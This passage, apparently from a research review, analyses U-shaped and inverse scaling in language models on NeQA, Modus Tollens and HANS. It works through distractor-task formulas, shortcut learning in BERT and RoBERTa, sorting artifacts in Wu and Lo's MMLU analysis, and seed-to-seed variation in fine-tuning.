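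In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, *a* rises linearly with scale, while *n* follows an S-shaped curve that stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. The S-shape makes the dip deep, but a U doesn't require it. If *a* rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 while *n* rises steadily from 0 to 1, accuracy still falls at first, to about 44% a quarter of the way along, and then rises to 100%. A U-shaped curve is therefore not evidence of a sudden change in either skill.

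Zhang and colleagues measured *a* as accuracy on the original questions. They measured negation understanding as accuracy at telling original questions from negated ones, where guessing gives 50%. In the GPT-3 Text Series, GPT-3 models trained further on human preferences, question answering improved fairly steadily. Negation understanding stayed at about 50% up to the first version of davinci, the largest model, and reached 95% in the second version.

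Their figures allow a check of the formula. To turn the negation score into *n*, they subtract 0.5 and divide by 0.5, so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The last two columns compare the accuracy that the formula then predicts with the accuracy they found:

| Model | Plain questions | Telling negated from plain | *n* | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
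| GPT-3 davinci | 76% | 53% | 0.06 | 27% | 33% |
| Text Series davinci, version 1 | 88% | 51% | 0.02 | 14% | 31% |
| Text Series davinci, version 2 | 94% | 95% | 0.90 | 85% | 56% |
| Text Series davinci, version 3 | 95% | 99% | 0.98 | 93% | 71% |

The formula predicts the right direction but overstates both the dip and the recovery. Zhang and colleagues meant it to explain the shape of the curves, not to predict exact scores. Still, the size of the error suggests that a model can recognize a negated question without using the negation when it answers. The actual accuracies imply that *n* is about 0.25, 0.57 and 0.73 in the three versions of the Text Series davinci. These values rise much more evenly than 0.02, 0.90 and 0.98, so some of the steepness of the S-curve may come from the test used to measure it. The rise also occurs between successive versions of davinci, so it reflects changes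 in training at least as much as size.

The effect of solved examples without reasoning gives the formula some unexpected support. Such examples lowered the accuracy of the first Text Series davinci from 31% to 9%, and that of Cohere's two largest models from 38% to 8%. Zhang and colleagues think the examples teach a model the format of the answers more than how they relate to the questions. In the formula, this would raise *a* and leave *n* near zero, pushing accuracy towards zero.

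The best evidence about the cause comes from a training experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They took sentences labelled as positive or negative and added a statement after each one that this "does suggest it is" good or bad. In a small share of cases, they wrote "does not suggest" instead and kept the statement true. They fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 on this text, then tested how the models completed the negated statement. After one pass through the data, the scaling curve was inverse when 0.01% of the sentences had a negation, U-shaped at 0.1% and positive at 1%. Training for three passes turned the inverse curve into a U-shaped one and the U-shaped curve into a positive one.

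Changing only the number of negated examples produced all three shapes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training reduces the average error, so a model learns the common pattern first and rare exceptions later, when there is little error left to reduce elsewhere. Negated sentences would then be like the few counterexamples to word overlap in MNLI.

Averaging can also hide a drop in performance on some questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped the questions of several tests by difficulty. Performance on hard questions fell with scale and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and then improved steadily. The two trends initially offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began its final rise.

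### A task where every answer is "Yes"

Modus Tollens looks like the most dramatic case of inverse scaling in the contest and is the hardest to interpret. Each of its 1,236 items gives two statements and a conclusion, such as "If Anna has a pet, she has a cat. Anna has no cat. Therefore, Anna has no pet." The model has to judge whether the conclusion is correct. The conclusion is always correct, so the right answer to every item is "Yes".

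In most model families, accuracy fell from near 100% in small models to near 0% in large ones. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the fall to imitation, since people often get this form of argument wrong and the training text may contain many such errors. But they acknowledge that the scores are probably so extreme because the correct answer is always "Yes". A small model that answers "Yes" to every prompt scores 100% without using any logic. A larger model that gives "No" a slightly higher probability scores 0%, even if the two answers are almost equally likely in both models. Accuracy also flipped several times during training within a single model size, which fits a small bias changing direction better than a model gaining and losing a skill.

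Unlike HANS, Modus Tollens has no second half to cancel out a response bias. It gives only one accuracy, which is not enough to calculate both discrimination and criterion. Adding invalid arguments with similar wording would solve this. For example, "If Anna has a cat, she has a pet; Anna has no cat; therefore Anna has no pet" should get a "No", because Anna may have a dog.

PaLM's scores of 100%, 0%, 58% and 76% therefore form a U, but they don't show how well any of the four models reasons. When the models wrote out their reasoning, all four scored above 99%. Better logic may explain the larger models' gains, but even the 1B model scored 99.6%, which it could have done by copying the pattern of the worked example.

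### What newer models score

GPT-4 was the first model to do well on several of the tasks at once. It was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, and did well on Into the Unknown and Hindsight Neglect. But it scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, ran nine of the 11 tasks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can write out long reasoning before they answer. All three models stayed above 98% accuracy on Modus Tollens, and most results on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were nearly perfect. More reasoning did not change accuracy on NeQA or Into the Unknown, and it raised accuracy on Resisting Correction. The main exception was Memo Trap, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without.

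The distractor in NeQA still misleads small models. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2 without examples in the prompt. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 38% and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 63%. In earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3 davinci, with 175 billion parameters, scored only 33%. If the Llama models follow the same curve, its low point now lies at a far smaller size.

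Tan and Blanco also report that after fine-tuning, BERT-large scored 70% and RoBERTa-large scored 42%. They consider a similar gap after extra training consistent with inverse scaling. But the two models are almost the same size, so something other than size must cause the gap.

In a further experiment, the Llama models were trained further to predict whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article contains a negation. The best version of the 3-billion model rose to 73%, and the best version of the 1-billion model rose to 45%, still below 50%. Extra training on sentences without negation raised the larger model only to 67% and lowered the smaller one to 31%.

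Open-ended questions show that current large models have not fully left stage 2 either. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) added a negation to questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", so that "Madrid" became the one capital the model must not name. Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated its original answer in about 40% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the rate fell with size, from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion. Because the test includes only questions the model gets right, the share of changed answers is a fairly direct estimate of *n*, and it rises steadily with model size in Gemma 3. A model may also repeat its answer because it takes such an odd question for a typing error.

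Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. However, Zhang and colleagues' formula assumes that the chance of a model registering the negation does not depend on how well it knows the answer. If that chance is lowest on the questions the model knows best, more knowledge can hurt performance even more than the formula implies.

Attention patterns in Gemma 3 suggest a reason. In one attention head that helps retrieve the answer, the negation reduces attention to words such as "Spain". This attention fell from 36% to 9% when the model successfully changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original one. The negation had an effect in both cases, but in the failures it was too weak to overturn the original answer. Stage 3 may therefore begin when the negation's growing influence overtakes that of the original answer,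 so accuracy could start to rise without any new mechanism appearing at that point.

### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning no longer lowered accuracy on most of the contest tasks, so Gema and colleagues built new tasks on which it does. In the simplest, the model reads about an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly every question correctly without extended reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of them when it reasoned at length. In its longer answers, it tended to consider the simple solution and then return to the irrelevant numbers.

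Another version resembles a distractor task more closely. The prompt describes a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, as in the well-known birthday problem, but the question is only how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse with more reasoning, and their answers often began by naming the birthday problem. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate. Gema and colleagues think these statements made the birthday problem harder to recognize, so o3 was less likely to solve it instead of counting the rooms.

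The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers varied the length. In some experiments, they set a reasoning budget in the prompt, which supports the claim that longer reasoning causes errors. In others, they compared the short and long answers among five attempts at each question. A model may write more when an attempt is already going badly, so a long answer can be a result of the error. DeepSeek R1's largest drop on the fruit question, from 70% to 30%, appeared only in the comparison of short and long answers.

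The same caution applies to *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which also compares five answers by length. Longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others when the prompt contained no irrelevant text. With misleading text added, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested.

Answer length may also explain some inverse scaling with model size. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems, or 7.7%. Some problems would fall in that group by chance alone. But requiring brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on the 115 problems by 26 points and reduced their gap with the small models from 44 points to 15. The large models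 could evidently solve many of these problems but made mistakes when they gave longer answers.

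## Is accuracy on HANS a case of U-shaped scaling?

Overall accuracy on HANS stays near 50% and then rises, so it does not follow a U. But accuracy on the non-entailment half could follow a U that doesn't show in the average. It would start well above zero, fall as models learn the shortcut and recover as they abandon it. Experiments with BERT and RoBERTa document the recovery in detail, but there is much less evidence of the fall.

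### The shortcut as a distractor task

On HANS, the real task is to judge whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The distractor task is to check whether the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The two tasks have the same answer on the entailment half of the dataset and opposite answers on the non-entailment half.

Let *h* be the share of items on which the shortcut decides a model's answer, and *s* the model's accuracy on the remaining items. The accuracies on the non-entailment and entailment halves are then

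*N* = (1 − *h*)·*s* and *E* = *h* + (1 − *h*)·*s*.

Three hypothetical models illustrate what the distractor account predicts. The first has not learned the shortcut and guesses among MNLI's three labels, so its *s* is 33% on the entailment half and 67% on the non-entailment half.

| Stage | *h* | *s* | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut not yet learned | 0% | 33% or 67% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
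| Shortcut in control | 95% | 60% | 98% | 3% | 50.5% |
| Shortcut overcome | 10% | 90% | 91% | 81% | 86% |

Accuracy on the non-entailment half traces a U, while overall accuracy is flat and then rises. If *s̄* is the mean of *s* over the two halves, then

overall accuracy = 1/2 + (1 − *h*)(*s̄* − 1/2).

Overall accuracy therefore stays at 50% unless the model at least partly gives up the shortcut and also does better than guessing on the other items.

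If *s* is the same on both halves, *E* − *N* equals *h*, which is the HEUR score of Bandel and colleagues written as a fraction. Both unknowns then follow from the two accuracies. Their medians for lexical overlap items give:

| Model | Epochs | *h* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 94% | 57% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 19% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 64% | 76% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 15% | 80% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 90% | 94% |
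| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 21% | 97% |

After six epochs, BERT-base has largely stopped using the shortcut but does little better than guessing without it, which is consistent with its flat *d*′. For RoBERTa-base, the two analyses give different results. Its *d*′ more than doubled between the first and sixth epochs, but *s* hardly changes in this analysis, which would mean that the model could already judge the pairs and came to use the shortcut less. Two accuracies are not enough to determine which description is right.

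The figures for weak models also depend on the assumption that *s* is equal on both halves. If BERT-base guessed among three labels whenever the shortcut did not determine its answer, its scores after six epochs would imply an *h* of about 39%, twice the value in the table.

### Does accuracy fall as models grow?

BERT-tiny, the smallest model in the HANS experiments, scored 50% overall in every run by Bhargava and colleagues, with a standard deviation of at most 0.02 points. A model that guessed at random on each of the 30,000 items would vary by about 0.3 points between runs. Scores this consistently close to 50% suggest that BERT-tiny gives nearly every item the same label.

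Scores for the separate halves confirm this. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the same two-layer network on MNLI six times. It averaged 99.8% on the entailment half and 0.4% on the non-entailment half, while BERT-base scored 98.1% and 26.7%. So the smallest model is already at the bottom of the U, and accuracy on the non-entailment half only rises as models get larger.

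Sanh and colleagues also examined 1,000 MNLI training examples that the small network got wrong with high confidence. In 51% it predicted "entailment", and in most of these the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. In another 46% it predicted "contradiction", nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation. The network had thus learned at least two shortcuts, even though it reached only 67% accuracy on MNLI.

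If accuracy falls with size, it must do so in models below about 4 million parameters, or in models with less pre-training. Pre-training is probably not essential for learning the shortcut, since DA and ESIM, which predate BERT, also scored close to zero on the non-entailment half. Matching words is a very easy distractor task because, unlike the one in NeQA, it doesn't require knowing facts such as that a beagle is a dog.

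### Does accuracy fall during fine-tuning?

The fall is more likely to appear early in fine-tuning. The layer that outputs the labels starts with random values, so an untrained classifier's expected accuracy on the non-entailment half is 67%, the same as guessing at random among three labels. A classifier with only two labels would start at 50%.

A single run may start far from 67% accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS. HANS items are so alike that an untrained classifier will probably give most of them the same label, so its accuracy on that half will be near 0% or near 100%. About a third of runs would then start near 0%, with almost no room to fall, and the 67% would appear only as an average over many seeds.

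Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, observed such a fall with an artificial shortcut. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI training pairs. The number stood for one of the three labels, and that label was correct in 60% to 90% of these pairs, depending on the experiment. They fine-tuned BERT-base on the whole dataset and tested it on pairs where the number was always right and on pairs where it was always wrong.

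Within 10,000 training steps, accuracy rose to 100% on pairs with the right number and fell to almost 0% on pairs with the wrong number. A model guessing among three labels would get 33% on either set. By the end of training, accuracy on the pairs with wrong numbers had recovered to between 62% and 79%, making the curve U-shaped. The table gives the final accuracies and the values of *h* and *s* that they imply.

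| Training pairs with a correct number | Test: number right | Test: number wrong | *h* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 61.7% | 35% | 96% |
| 80% | 95.3% | 70.4% | 25% | 94% |
| 70% | 92.8% | 75.5% | 17% | 91% |
| 60% | 90.9% | 78.5% | 12% | 90% |

The recovery was stronger when the training data had more counterexamples. The table also shows a weakness of the model with *h* and *s*. In all four experiments, BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs was about 84%, yet *s* is between 90% and 96%. BERT probably relied on the number mainly for pairs that were hard for it and judged the easier ones on their content. A high *s* therefore does not mean that a model could judge every item that well. The 94% for RoBERTa-base after one epoch describes only the tenth of items that the shortcut did not decide, and these may have been the easiest.

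With the real overlap shortcut, any fall in accuracy must happen very early. Utama and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of BERT-base for three passes over 2,000 MNLI examples, less than 2% of one epoch on the full dataset. One copy learned nothing. The other nine scored 79% to 85% on MNLI pairs that a simple overlap-based classifier gets right, but only 56% to 59% on pairs the classifier gets wrong. This gap suggests that these nine already used word overlap, although the second group of pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

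Most published HANS results start too late to show what happened early in fine-tuning. Bandel and colleagues first measured accuracy on the two halves of HANS after one epoch, or about 12,000 updates. Zhou and colleagues tracked HANS accuracy throughout fine-tuning but plotted only the overall score, where a fall on one half and a rise on the other can cancel out. A limited search found no results that scored the two halves separately before the end of the first epoch.

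Even if researchers find the fall, accuracy could exaggerate its steepness. When Utama and colleagues trained BERT for one pass on 5,000 examples with the artificial shortcut, the model gave most of its chosen labels a probability of about 40%, just above the 33% expected from guessing. With probabilities so close together, a slight shift towards "entailment" across all examples could reduce accuracy on the non-entailment half from 67% to near zero.

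### A high score can come from either side of the U

If accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, a model that scores 30% on the non-entailment half of HANS could be on either the falling or the rising side. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a possible example among 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and his colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI with different seeds.

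On lexical overlap, copies that did better on the non-entailed items also tended to do better on MNLI. But on the constituent items, copies that resisted the shortcut tended to do worse on MNLI and on most of the other test sets. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that these copies had failed to learn the grammar that the shortcut requires. If so, they would be at the first stage of the U for this shortcut, although their scores make them look more advanced.

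The conjecture leaves a puzzle, because a copy that only matched words would get non-entailed constituent items wrong. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains every word of "The artist slept" but doesn't entail it. To get this item right, a copy that knew no grammar would need some other reason not to answer "entailment", such as the word "if" in the premise.

For each of the three shortcuts, copies that scored higher on the non-entailment half tended to score lower on the entailment half. In the model above, this happens when the copies differ mainly in *h*, since a larger *h* raises *E* and lowers *N*, while differences in *s* would move both accuracies in the same direction. But differences in response bias would also produce this negative correlation, so it does not show that the copies followed the shortcut to different degrees.

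### Opposite trends on hard and easy questions

Wu and Lo found that U-shaped scaling on hard questions offsets inverted-U scaling on easy ones until performance on the easy ones starts to rise again. On MMLU, they tested 56 language models from families such as Pythia, Llama and Qwen, and divided the 14,042 four-option questions into ten equal groups by difficulty. Overall accuracy stayed flat up to about 3 × 10^22 training operations and then rose.

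To see these trends, they needed a score that registers small changes in probability. They used

score = −(1/*K*) Σₜ (1 − *p*ₜ)²,

where *K* is the number of questions and *p*ₜ is the probability of the correct option for question *t*, as a share of the total for the four options. A perfect score is 0, and a model that gives every option 25% scores −0.56. Unlike the Brier score, this one does not depend on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

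Wu and Lo attribute the U-shaped scaling on hard questions to distractor tasks. One of these questions asks which way heat does not flow under the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave an average of 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. However, they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", so the example is weak evidence that they ignored the negation. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

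They also used the trends to forecast the rise from models below the threshold. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, has four steps:

1. Sort the questions into three groups by difficulty.
2. Fit a quadratic curve to the scores on the hard group and a fifth-degree polynomial to those on the easy group.
3. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them.
4. Convert the result into accuracy, using the nearly linear relation between score and accuracy in the smaller models.

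On MMLU, this method predicted an upturn that a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy missed. But Wu and Lo located the threshold by eye on a graph that included the larger models, so the forecast relied partly on the results it was meant to predict. It also depended on the choice of curve, as polynomials of higher degree predicted the trends poorly.

### How sorting by past scores can create a U

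Wu and Lo group questions by difficulty, which they define as the average score of the models below the threshold, and then plot the same models' scores on each group. This can produce opposite trends even if every model answers at random.

Suppose three models each answer 800 two-option questions by tossing a coin. All three will be wrong on about 100 questions and right on about 100 others. If a researcher labels these groups "hard" and "easy", the three models score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. A fourth, larger model that also tosses a coin scores about 50% on both. Performance seems to rise on hard questions and fall on easy ones from the third model to the fourth.

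We can add a still smaller model that gives both options 50% on every question. It does not affect the sorting, because its score is the same on every question. On Wu and Lo's scale, it gets −0.25 on both groups. The coin-tossing models, if they are fully confident, get −1 on the hard group and 0 on the easy one, and the fourth model averages −0.5 on both. Growing confidence and the way the questions were sorted therefore produce, on their own, a U on hard questions and an inverted U on easy ones.

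Real models do not guess at random, and the example does not reproduce the final improvement on easy questions. Still, luck seems to have affected some of the groups. One of the "easiest" MMLU questions asks roughly what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. Few people would call that easy, but the smaller models preferred the first option, 90%, which happens to be correct.

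Wu and Lo report some evidence against a pure sorting effect. They applied the same procedure to three tasks where performance improves steadily with scale, including ARC's science questions, and found neither the U nor the inverted U. This control is only partly reassuring, because on such tasks the smaller models already answer some questions correctly more often than chance, so the groups reflect real differences in difficulty more than luck.

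The U shape also depends on how performance is scored. When Wu and Lo used accuracy both to sort the questions and to plot the trends, accuracy on the hardest groups dropped to almost zero and stayed there. When they used the probability of the correct option without dividing by the total for all the options, inverse scaling disappeared on two of three datasets. They argue that this score doesn't capture the distraction because small models give all the listed options very low probabilities on hard questions. A better test of the sorting problem would use one set of models to rank the questions and a separate set to plot the trends.

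McCoy and his colleagues assigned each HANS item to a half before testing any model on it. If accuracy on the non-entailment half falls and then recovers, this kind of selection cannot be the cause.

### How far do the two halves of HANS cancel?

If a model's answers on HANS are unrelated to the correct label, changes in its accuracy on the two halves cancel exactly. The trends on hard and easy MMLU questions offset each other only roughly, and the test's design does not require them to.

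In the published scores, changes on the two halves of HANS also cancel out at a different point, mainly as models stop using the shortcut. Among Bandel and colleagues' BERT models after six epochs, BERT-mini scores 34 points lower than BERT-tiny on the entailment half and 33 points higher on the non-entailment half, so the average hardly moves. The average rises clearly only at BERT-large, where scores on both halves improve.

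Accuracy on the entailment half falls from 98% in BERT-tiny to 62% in BERT-base, then rises to 83% in BERT-large. The U is on that half, the opposite of what the distractor account predicts. In the model with *h* and *s*, *E* = *s* + *h*(1 − *s*), so accuracy on the entailment half drops if a model stops using the shortcut while its other judgments are still close to guesses, and recovers when those judgments improve. The BERT models' accuracy dipped because they lost a rule that had been giving them the right answers, so a dip followed by a rise need not mean that models first followed a distractor. The RoBERTa models show no such dip between one and six epochs, and stay at 98% or higher on the entailment half.

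### The training data teach the distractor

In the Inverse Scaling Prize, most distractors come from pre-training or from the prompt. A larger model may have learned the distractor task better before evaluation begins. On HANS, fine-tuning teaches the shortcut and the NLI labels together, which helps explain why even BERT-tiny already performs at floor level.

Changing the training set can raise or lower that floor without any change in model size. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* compares MNLI with SNLI, the older dataset on which MNLI was partly modelled. With ordinary training, BERT got 7% of the non-entailed lexical overlap items right after training on MNLI and 45% after SNLI. It got 99% of the entailed ones right in both cases, so training on SNLI had not made it generally less likely to predict "entailment". The older InferSent stayed at 1% to 2% on the non-entailed items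 with either dataset, so the change of data evidently helped only BERT.

More data can also push a model back towards the shortcut. Bhargava and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on selections of MNLI examples that had been hard for it in an earlier run. With about 25% of MNLI, it did well on both MNLI and HANS, but it lost its accuracy on HANS when they added another 13%. They found no comparable selection for BERT-base. A change from guessing to the shortcut could not have caused RoBERTa-large's fall in overall accuracy on HANS, since both give 50%. The model had apparently started to classify the pairs correctly and then stopped.

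The fact that the distractor comes from fine-tuning does not by itself rule out a U-shaped curve across model sizes. Fine-tuning also supplied the distractor in the GPT-2 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where the curve was inverse, U-shaped or positive depending on the share of negated sentences. HANS differs because a model needs little capacity to learn the distractor, so model size matters mostly for the recovery in accuracy.

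## What changes in a model when it stops using the shortcut?

As size or training increases, the average score on HANS may rise because every model gets somewhat better or because more models have abruptly stopped using the shortcut. It is also unclear whether a single model learns grammar it lacked or begins to use grammar it already had when it judges sentence pairs.

### A hundred copies of BERT

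McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT-base on MNLI for three epochs each. The copies started from the same pre-trained parameters and differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They performed similarly on MNLI, with scores between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93% of the items, and all 100 correctly labeled the same two thirds of the items.

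Their scores on non-entailed lexical overlap items ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The table shows the scores by construction.

| Non-entailed overlap items | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
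| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

The copies do not seem to divide into those that had dropped the shortcut and those that had kept it. If every copy scored either 5% or 55%, a mean of 28% would imply a standard deviation of about 25 points, twice the actual figure. No copy exceeded 76% on any of the five constructions, so no copy had fully mastered any of them. A copy that scores 40% on a construction gives different answers to sentences with the same structure, depending on their nouns and verbs.

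Response bias can't explain the spread either, because every copy got between 93% and 98% of the entailed overlap items right. Given that range, *d*′ is between −0.2 and 0.4 for the worst copy and between 1.6 and 2.2 for the best. This gap is about as large as the one between BERT-base and BERT-large in Bandel and colleagues' experiments. If there is a threshold in model size, a lucky fine-tuning run can evidently give BERT-base much of the improvement that comes from crossing it.

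### Two groups of solutions

Juneja and colleagues looked for structure in this variation by comparing the parameters of the same 100 copies. They took two copies, *A* and *B*, and blended their parameters in different proportions:

θ(α) = αθ_*A* + (1 − α)θ_*B*, with α between 0 and 1.

They then measured the MNLI loss of each blend. The loss stayed low all the way between some pairs of copies but rose partway between others, which means a barrier separates the two solutions in those pairs. Sorting the copies by the height of these barriers gave two groups.

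| Group | Copies | MNLI accuracy | Non-entailed overlap items | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% | 11.0 |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% | 3.3 |

The sorting used no HANS items, but the two groups behave differently on HANS. Juneja and colleagues say that copies in the smaller group treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Copies in the larger group resist the lexical overlap shortcut more often but are more likely to follow the constituent shortcut.

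However, the figures in the table imply that group membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in accuracy on these items, and nearly all the rest lies within the larger group. Juneja and colleagues also note that the link between position and behaviour is continuous. Members of the larger group that are close to the boundary behave a little more like the smaller group.

They found better evidence of a discrete choice in a related task, judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. As fine-tuning continued, copies near the boundary sometimes drifted into the better group, but copies near the centre of the worse group became more settled in it. If the same happens on MNLI, some copies would abandon the shortcut with longer fine-tuning while others would keep it, so the change would not happen at any single number of epochs.

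The split does not seem inevitable. Copies of RoBERTa formed no clear groups, and the groups in BERT largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer by itself before training the whole network.

### When scale changes the odds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that many sudden jumps with scale come from this kind of variation between runs. In their account, runs of the same model fall into a failing cluster and a successful one, and scale mainly changes the odds of landing in each. If π is the chance of success, the average score is

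average = π × (mean of successful runs) + (1 − π) × (mean of failed runs).

Suppose that failed runs score 5% and successful ones 95%:

| Model size | Chance of success | Most common score | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | 32% |
| 4 | 60% | 95% | 59% |
| 8 | 90% | 95% | 86% |

A graph with one run per model size will probably show a jump from 5% to 95% at a size that depends on chance, while the average over many runs rises steadily.

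Zhao and colleagues tested this with small transformers that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one low and one high. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of runs that exceeded 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

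One change was abrupt even across all the runs. The smallest models all failed, and the cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly once a model had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity for the task. The most common score jumped only at a larger size. "Threshold" could therefore mean the smallest size at which any run succeeds or the size at which most runs do, and readers can't distinguish the two from a graph with one run per size.

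All-or-nothing scoring alone does not explain the clusters. The researchers also measured the highest loss on any single digit in each sum, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities. When they averaged this loss over all sums, the runs still formed clusters.

They found something similar in a pre-trained language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, then trained 80 copies on news text with 10% MMLU questions mixed in. The copies fell into two clusters, one scoring close to 0% on MMLU and the other 25% or more. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or higher. Guessing among the four letters gives 25%, so the gap between the clusters mostly reflects whether copies answer in the right format, and less what they know about the subjects.

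In the experiment closest to HANS, models learn to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb. A simpler rule moves the first one, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fit both rules, and the test includes only sentences where the rules disagree. With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models scored around 70%, apparently without settling on either rule. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. Here extra capacity made models more consistent, but some consistently used the wrong rule.

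Zhao and colleagues also explain some U-shaped curves without appealing to a distractor task. In a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as they made the models wider, but accuracy among the runs that scored at least 50% rose steadily. The average was U-shaped because the share of successful runs changed with width.

### Does HANS fit this pattern?

The 100 copies of BERT-base fit the pattern only loosely, because they form two groups whose scores overlap. The best copy in the smaller group scored about 16% on the non-entailed overlap items. If scores in the larger group are roughly normal, about a tenth of its members scored no higher. In the experiments with addition and questions, the clusters were often near opposite ends of the scale.

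Results for BERT-large fit the pattern even less well. With Bhargava and colleagues' trainer, BERT-large averaged 77.8% on HANS, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs. If that average came from a mix of runs at 50% and runs at 100%, the standard deviation would be about 25 points. Each model had only a few runs, so a rare failure could have gone unnoticed, but the late rise clearly came from improvement in typical runs rather than a growing share of perfect ones.

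Shared pre-training may hide some of the randomness. Zhao and colleagues trained their small models from scratch, whereas every copy of BERT-base started from the same pre-trained network. McCoy and colleagues expect that copies would differ more if researchers also repeated the pre-training. Published curves of HANS accuracy against model size generally use a single pre-trained network at each size, so the size at which accuracy rises could partly depend on which networks happened to turn out well.

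### Teaching BERT with a few hundred sentences

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, asked whether BERT lacks the grammar that HANS requires or has it and fails to use it. Under their Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, pre-training did not give BERT the necessary information about sentence structure. Under their Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT has this information, but MNLI contains too few examples that show its relevance to entailment.

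The hypotheses predict different effects from extra training data. If BERT has the grammar but doesn't use it for inference, a few examples of one construction should improve its judgments on others too. If it lacks the grammar, it will need many examples of every construction.

In the most successful version of the experiment, the researchers took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair neutral. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times with each amount. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. The values in the last two columns of the table come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published averages.

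| Added pairs | Entailed overlap items | Non-entailed overlap items | *d*′ | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 28% | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 101 | 93% | 46% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| 405 | 77% | 71% | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| 1,215 | 77% | 73% | 1.4 | −0.1 |

Adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, raised accuracy on the non-entailed items by 43 points. Min and colleagues see this as support for the Missed Connection Hypothesis, especially because the improvement extended beyond swapped subjects and objects. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on relative clauses. Adding scrambled sentences with random labels did not help, so the gain depended on the structure of the examples.

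*d*′ stayed nearly constant, which means that on average the models were hardly better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones after the extra training. They had mainly stopped favouring "entailment". This is consistent with Min and colleagues' view that much of the ability was already there, but the added pairs did little to increase it.

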